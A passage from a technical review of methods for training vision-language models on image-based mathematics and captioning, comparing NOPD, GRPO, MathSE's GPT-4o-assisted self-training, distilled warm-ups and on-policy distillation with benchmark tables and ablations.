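| Training | Outside help | Qwen3.5-2B, Geometry3K | Qwen3.5-2B, others | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Geometry3K | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 73.2 | 58.7 | 35.4 | 47.6 |
| Ordinary distillation | larger model | 73.2 | 57.7 | 38.8 | 48.5 |
| On-policy distillation | larger model | 77.2 | 62.2 | 54.8 | 51.7 |
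| GRPO | answer key | 78.4 | 62.0 | 52.1 | 51.3 |
| NOPD | none | 78.0 | 62.5 | 55.2 | 53.3 |

NOPD did about as well as both GRPO, which used known answers, and on-policy distillation from a much larger model. Its leads on Geometry3K are too small to mean much on a test of about 600 questions, but it also had the highest average on the other benchmarks for both students. NOPD used one attempt per question in each step, while GRPO used eight.

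Giving the teacher known solutions added little to NOPD. On Geometry3K, Qwen3.5-2B scored 76.4% when the teacher saw the solution instead of a cleaner image, and 78.5% when the teacher saw both, only half a point above NOPD alone.

The gain of nearly 20 points for the 7-billion-parameter model doesn't prove that it learned to see better. Ye and colleagues found that GRPO on the same dataset kept 78% of its benefit when every training image was plain grey. NOPD also shortens responses, and Qwen3.5-2B used 57.9% fewer tokens on MathVista after training. If the 7-billion-parameter model's responses shrank similarly, more of them would have reached an answer within the test's limit of 2,048 tokens. Comparing the accuracy of only the finished responses would show how much this contributed to the gain.

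A larger experiment used about 129,000 questions from ten datasets and tested three models on 12 benchmarks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on all 12, by an average of 5.6 points. The gains were smaller for the two stronger models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking (2.3 points) and GLM-4.6V-Flash (1.6 points). This version used some outside help, because another model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, had removed questions that didn't need an image. The questions also came from existing datasets, whereas V-Zero's model wrote its own.

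Because NOPD needs no final answer, it also works on tasks where voting would be difficult, such as captioning. Two good captions of a photograph rarely use the same words, so there is no majority to count. CaptionQA tests how many questions about an image can be answered from its caption alone. After 200 training steps with 50,000 images, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on this test rose from 75.3% to 82.3%.

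## MathSE and other recipes that combine a teacher with the model's own attempts

V-Zero and NOPD use neither an answer key nor a larger model, but many other recipes mix a teacher's rationales with the model's own. In *MathSE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), such a mixture did better than the same amount of data from the teacher alone. The paper first came out in November 2025 and appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026.

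The name stands for "Mathematical Self-Evolving", but GPT-4o contributes at three separate points. The procedure runs as follows.

1. GPT-4o writes rationales for part of a large collection of mathematics problems with images, mostly at school level. The base model trains on roughly 100,000 of them.
2. The trained model attempts the remaining problems.
3. A reward model judges each attempt as right or wrong. For a wrong one, it also names the faulty step and explains the error.
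4. The attempts judged right join the training set, and the model trains on the larger set. Two rounds of steps 2 to 4 add about 150,000 rationales.
5. GPT-4o receives the attempts that are still wrong, along with the reward model's comments, and writes corrected solutions.
6. The reward model checks the corrections, and the model trains on everything, now about 280,000 rationales.

In MathSE, GPT-4o writes the reflections on failed attempts, and the model's own text makes up only a little over half of the final training set. GPT-4o uses the failed attempts to identify what to fix, but the model doesn't train on them. R3V, by contrast, trains the model to correct its own wrong attempts.

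The reward model serves as the answer key, and it also depends on GPT-4o. Chen, Yang and colleagues made it by fine-tuning CogVLM2, an open vision-language model, on 30,000 right solutions and 30,000 wrong ones in which GPT-4o had located and explained the error. On a test of 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong solutions, it accepted 94.2% of the right ones and rejected all of the wrong ones. A version trained to give only a verdict accepted 85.4% and rejected 99.9%, so learning to explain errors mainly helped the model accept more right solutions. Rejecting every wrong solution is surprisingly good for a model of this size. The right and wrong solutions may have differed in style as well as correctness, which would make the test easier than judging new attempts.

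### What each stage of MathSE added

The main test, MathVL-test, has 2,000 problems from the same source as much of the training data. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training data | Rationales | CogVLM2 | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.85 | 40.60 | 33.20 |
| GPT-4o's rationales | 100,000 | 55.35 | 48.80 | 58.45 |
| With the model's own attempts | 240,000 | 62.35 | 55.15 | 64.45 |
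| With GPT-4o's corrections | 280,000 | 64.70 | 57.00 | 65.13 |

GPT-4o's first batch of training data produced the largest gain for all three models. The models' own attempts then added 6 to 7 points, and GPT-4o's corrections added another 0.7 to 2.4.

These totals combine many gains with many losses. In the last stage, CogVLM2 solved 276 problems it had previously failed but failed 229 it had previously solved, a net gain of 47. The first stage turned 35% of the base model's right answers into wrong ones. That share fell to 28% and 23% in the two self-training rounds and 18% in the last stage. Stronger models tend to answer more consistently, so the trend doesn't show that any one source of text did less damage.

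On other benchmarks, most of the improvement was in geometry. Qwen2-VL-7B rose from 43.8% to 69.7% on the geometry problems in MathVista but only from 59.4% to 60.6% on MathVista as a whole. The geometry scores are consistent with a subset of 208 of the 1,000 test questions, so accuracy on the other questions fell from about 64% to 58%. By the same calculation, accuracy on those other questions did not change for InternVL2.5-8B and rose by about 8 points for CogVLM2.

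### The same amount of data from GPT-4o alone

To test whether the model's own attempts were worth including, Chen, Yang and colleagues trained CogVLM2 on about 240,000 rationales written entirely by GPT-4o and filtered by the same reward model. It scored 58.00%, compared with 62.35% when trained on the mixture of 90,000 rationales from GPT-4o and 150,000 of its own. Adding more GPT-4o text had diminishing returns, as going from 100,000 to 240,000 rationales added only 2.65 points.

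In the LLaVA-Reasoner experiment, GPT-4o's rationales worked better than the model's own, but this doesn't contradict the CogVLM2 result. The LLaVA-Reasoner model had seen only 450 written rationales before it began generating its own, while CogVLM2 had already trained on about 100,000. A model may need a lot of teacher text before its own attempts become better training data than more teacher text.

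GPT-4o was also a weak teacher for this test, scoring only 51.05%, which CogVLM2 had passed after the first stage. A teacher still well ahead of its student might have kept helping for longer. The mixture may also have benefited from more training time, because the model trained again each time the set grew. The comparison covers only one model and one test from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't show which kind of text transfers better.

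The other main ablation tested the corrections. CogVLM2 scored 62.35% without them, 64.25% when GPT-4o supplied both the comments on the errors and the corrected solutions, and 64.70% when the reward model supplied the comments. The last two scores differ by nine problems out of 2,000, so the small reward model's comments were about as useful as GPT-4o's.

However, GPT-4o wrote the solutions in both versions. Chen, Yang and colleagues didn't test having the student correct its own attempts or having GPT-4o solve the failed problems from scratch. The gain may come from studying the mistakes or simply from 40,000 extra solutions to hard problems.

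### Questions the student never solves

A model can't collect correct rationales for a question that it always fails, but a teacher may be able to solve it. The clearest evidence that training on a teacher's rationales extends the range of questions a model can solve comes from text-only mathematics. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two versions of it, one trained by reinforcement learning and the other on long rationales from DeepSeek-R1, a large text-only reasoning model. The version trained on DeepSeek-R1's rationales had a higher pass@k than the original at every k tested, while the version trained by reinforcement learning fell below the original at large k, as their vision-language model had.

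Yue and colleagues also found that, on a set of competition problems, the original model could with enough attempts solve nearly every problem that the model trained with reinforcement learning could. The original model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions. They conclude from this that reinforcement learning selects among existing ways of reasoning, while distillation introduces new ones. Their experiment on image questions did not include a distilled model, so it supports only the claim about reinforcement learning.

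*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), also text-only, disputes the second half. The distilled model had reportedly learned from 800,000 DeepSeek-R1 responses, which could contain a lot of mathematics that was new to the original model. The study therefore added a second distilled model, trained only on the teacher's responses to questions that the original already answered correctly in some attempts. It attributes the first distilled model's wider range to new knowledge rather than new patterns of reasoning. If that is right, restricting a teacher to questions within the student's reach would remove much of the teacher's value.

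The limit on reinforcement learning isn't absolute either. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* found that, for text-only models, it depends on which problems the model trains on.

Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Synergy Dilemma of Long-CoT SFT and RL*, measured how much a vision-language model gained from training at different levels of difficulty. They had Qwen2.5-VL-7B attempt every test question 16 times and sorted the questions into five levels by its success rate, with at most one success per question at the hardest level. They then trained the model on one set of 34,000 questions in two ways, by fine-tuning on long rationales in the style of DeepSeek-R1 and by GRPO.

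Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the easiest questions but helped more as difficulty rose, and it overtook GRPO at one or both of the two hardest levels. GRPO helped at every level. Because easy questions are common in these benchmarks, GRPO had the higher average across five of them, at 55.1% compared with 51.4% for fine-tuning. The untrained model averaged 50.3%.

The style of the rationales probably explains some of the losses on easy questions. After fine-tuning, the model's responses were more than ten times as long, and its answers to one benchmark contained the word "wait" about 249,000 times, up from zero. The teacher, DeepSeek-R1, supplied 1,000 text-only solutions. A vision-language model fine-tuned on them wrote the 34,000 rationales, and questions it failed eight times in a row were dropped. The gains on hard questions therefore came without a stronger model directly supplying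 solutions to the image questions.

### Distilled warm-ups before reinforcement learning

A student can already produce its own rationales, so training on them may disturb its other abilities less than training on text from an unfamiliar model. The strongest sign of such disturbance comes from experiments that warm up the student on distilled text before GRPO, although their results at first seem to contradict one another.

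In *SFT or RL?* (Chen, Tu and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek-R1 wrote rationales for image questions without seeing the images, using captions from GPT-4o and, for some datasets, extra descriptions. Fine-tuning on 25,000 of the cleaned-up rationales lowered Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average on six mathematical benchmarks from 31.8% to 21.6%, and using 126,000 lowered it to 12.7%. On two of the benchmarks, the Qwen2.5-VL models lost up to 98% of their scores after training on the larger set. A drop that large may partly reflect answers that couldn't be parsed for scoring.

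The damage from the warm-up remained after GRPO. Models that had the warm-up started GRPO with higher rewards, about 0.20 compared with 0.05, because they had already practised on similar questions. But the model without a warm-up soon overtook them and finished at about 0.50, while the model with 10,000 warm-up examples reached about 0.35.

Yu, He and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* with experiments in which the warm-up usually helped. Their rationales came from Qwen2.5-VL models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, the same family as the students. The table lists average scores from the three projects. Each project used its own benchmarks, so only the two scores in the same row are comparable.

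| Who wrote the warm-up rationales | Student | GRPO alone | Warm-up, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, from captions | Qwen2-VL-7B | 32.5 | 19.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32B | Qwen2-VL-7B | 45.7 | 50.2 |
| A model trained on DeepSeek-R1's text | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.1 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.2 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 47.8 | 51.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 32B | Qwen2-VL-2B | 31.4 | 34.7 |

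The warm-up hurt both 7-billion-parameter students when its rationales came directly or indirectly from DeepSeek-R1, and helped both when they came from Qwen models. Its effect therefore depends on the rationales used.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the important factor is how closely the rationales match the student's own writing. To test this, they fine-tuned on the 34,000 rationales from *The Synergy Dilemma*, and scores on three general image benchmarks fell further than after fine-tuning on the Qwen rationales. The way *SFT or RL?* selected its 25,000 examples also fits this explanation. It kept the rationales that two Qwen models predicted least well, on the view that harder examples teach more, and this made the warm-up data even less like the student's own text.

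The Qwen warm-up lowered the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's average over five general image benchmarks from 69.3% to 67.4%, even though the training text was close to the model's own and some of the rationales came from an identical model. GRPO alone lowered the average about as much, to 67.1%.

The quality and difficulty of the rationales matter as well as their familiarity, since a small amount of unfamiliar text can help. In *The Synergy Dilemma*, fine-tuning on just 1,000 text-only solutions from DeepSeek-R1 raised the average from 50.3% to 52.5%, more than the 34,000 rationales about images did. Fine-tuning on solutions to the same problems by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash instead lowered it to 48.7%. *Advancing Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) likewise found that two text-only sets gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a better start than two sets with images, and suggests that the image sets were too simple.

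The student's strength also affects how much a warm-up helps. A warm-up helps a weak model produce more of the successes that GRPO needs. With DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the warm-up added 7.0 points for the weakest of Yu and colleagues' four students, a 2-billion-parameter model, and nothing for the strongest.

*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) reported earlier that a warm-up followed by GRPO beat either stage alone. Yu and colleagues built their training data by the same recipe, so the two results aren't fully independent. The earlier project also tried using wrong attempts in the warm-up, joining a wrong attempt to a right one with a sentence beginning "Wait". The paper cautions that such phrases don't indicate better reasoning. Responses that contained them were right about 20% of the time in the untrained model and 19% in two models trained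 with GRPO.

Chen, Yu and colleagues looked for a better way to combine fine-tuning and GRPO, but none of the four methods they tried beat the 55.1% from GRPO alone. Alternating between the two gave 53.6%, mixing data from both models gave 54.0%, and averaging the models' parameters gave 54.3%. Using parts of the rationales as hints and gradually removing them gave 54.9%.

### Hints and scores in place of text to copy

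A teacher can also help without writing the text that the student learns to imitate. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the model a rationale as a temporary hint, but only after the model's own attempts fail, to keep it from depending on hints. The model then writes a new attempt, and is never trained to reproduce the rationale. The method improved both text-only and vision-language models. Its hints resemble those in STaR, but give a whole rationale instead of only the answer.

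In on-policy distillation, one of the comparison methods in the NOPD experiments, the student trains only on text it wrote itself, with guidance from a larger, stronger teacher at every token. The loss is the same as in NOPD, except that the teacher supplies the target probabilities and both models see the clean image. Recent open models, including Qwen3, use on-policy distillation as a regular stage of training.

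*Visual-Advantage On-Policy Distillation for Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) compared it with other methods for training Qwen3-VL-2B on the 2,100 training problems in Geometry3K. The teachers were larger Qwen3-VL models. The table gives averages over three mathematical and five general image benchmarks.

| Training | Teacher | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.1 | 64.3 |
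| Ordinary distillation | 8B | 42.8 | 64.1 |
| GRPO | – | 44.5 | 65.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 4B | 45.3 | 64.4 |
| On-policy distillation | 8B | 45.4 | 64.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 32B | 51.1 | 65.3 |
| Weighted on-policy distillation | 8B | 48.3 | 66.1 |
| Weighted on-policy distillation | 32B | 54.8 | 67.3 |

With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, on-policy distillation scored only slightly higher than GRPO in mathematics and slightly lower on general questions. The 32-billion-parameter teacher added almost 6 points in mathematics. Using 39,000 training problems with the 8-billion-parameter teacher added only 1 point, so a better teacher helped much more than extra problems.

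The weighted version addresses a gap in what the student learns. Most words in a rationale don't depend on details of the image, so a student can come to resemble its teacher without reading the image any better. For each token, Liu, Lv and colleagues calculated the visual advantage,

$$a_t=\max\left(0,\;\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,I)-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x,\tilde I)\right),$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\tilde I$ is the image with its fine detail removed. If the teacher gives the number "8" a probability of 0.8 with the clear image and 0.1 with the blurred one, the advantage is $\log 8\approx2.08$. For a word that is equally likely either way, it is zero.

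A tenth of the tokens accounted for about 93% of the total. Leaving those tokens out of the loss lowered accuracy on MathVerse by about 2.9 points, while leaving out a random tenth lowered it by about 0.3. The weighted version gives more weight to such tokens and to attempts that contain more of them.

During ordinary on-policy distillation, the average visual advantage of the student's text stayed nearly flat while its accuracy rose. Liu, Lv and colleagues take this as a sign that the student wasn't relying on the image more. The measure is indirect, though, because it shows how much the teacher relies on the image to predict the student's words. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) gives a theoretical reason for the same concern. The loss compares only the final probabilities, which a student can match without using the same evidence as the teacher.

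### When the teacher doesn't finish its solutions

The teacher has to give good advice on the student's text, including text that already contains mistakes. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* with the same pair of models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Qwen3-VL-2B. They compared on-policy distillation with fine-tuning on the teacher's correct solutions, and trained four models in each setting.

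On ChartQA, where the teacher finished 99% of its solutions, on-policy distillation reached 82.6% with 300 questions. Fine-tuning reached 79.9% with the same number, or 81.6% after the team shortened its training, and 84.0% with all 3,000 questions. On-policy distillation therefore had at most a small advantage.

On Geometry3K, the teacher finished only 78% of its solutions within the limit of 1,536 tokens. With 900 training problems, the fine-tuned students scored 48.1% and the students trained with on-policy distillation scored 40.2%. Most of the gap came from unfinished solutions, since the fine-tuned students finished 76% of the test problems and the on-policy students finished 63%. Raising the limit to 4,096 tokens widened the gap, because the fine-tuned students completed more than half of their unfinished solutions while the on-policy students mostly kept writing without finishing.

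The likely cause is that the teacher also often fails to finish when it continues the student's unfinished attempts. Given the first 256 tokens of an attempt the student never finished, the teacher reached an answer 34% of the time, compared with 90% for attempts the student did finish. At every position in the unfinished attempts, the teacher gave the end-of-response token a probability below 0.001, so the loss trains the student to keep writing. Unfinished attempts may come from harder problems, so Yang and colleagues don't treat this as proof that the teacher caused the failure.

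When Yang and colleagues applied on-policy distillation to the fine-tuned students, it even reversed what they had learned from fine-tuning, and the share of finished solutions fell from 76% to 62%. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because a filter can remove bad solutions before training. For this task, removing unfinished solutions mattered more than checking the answers. Keeping every solution that reached an answer, right or wrong, gave 47.3%, just 0.8 points below keeping only the correct ones.

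Other experiments on Geometry3K favour on-policy distillation. Liu, Lv and colleagues found that it outperformed ordinary distillation with the same pair of models, but they tested on other benchmarks and reported the best checkpoint from each run. In the NOPD experiments, which did test on Geometry3K, on-policy distillation also beat fine-tuning on the same teacher's solutions. Neither project reports how often the teacher finished the student's attempts, a figure that would show whether a more reliable teacher explains the better results.
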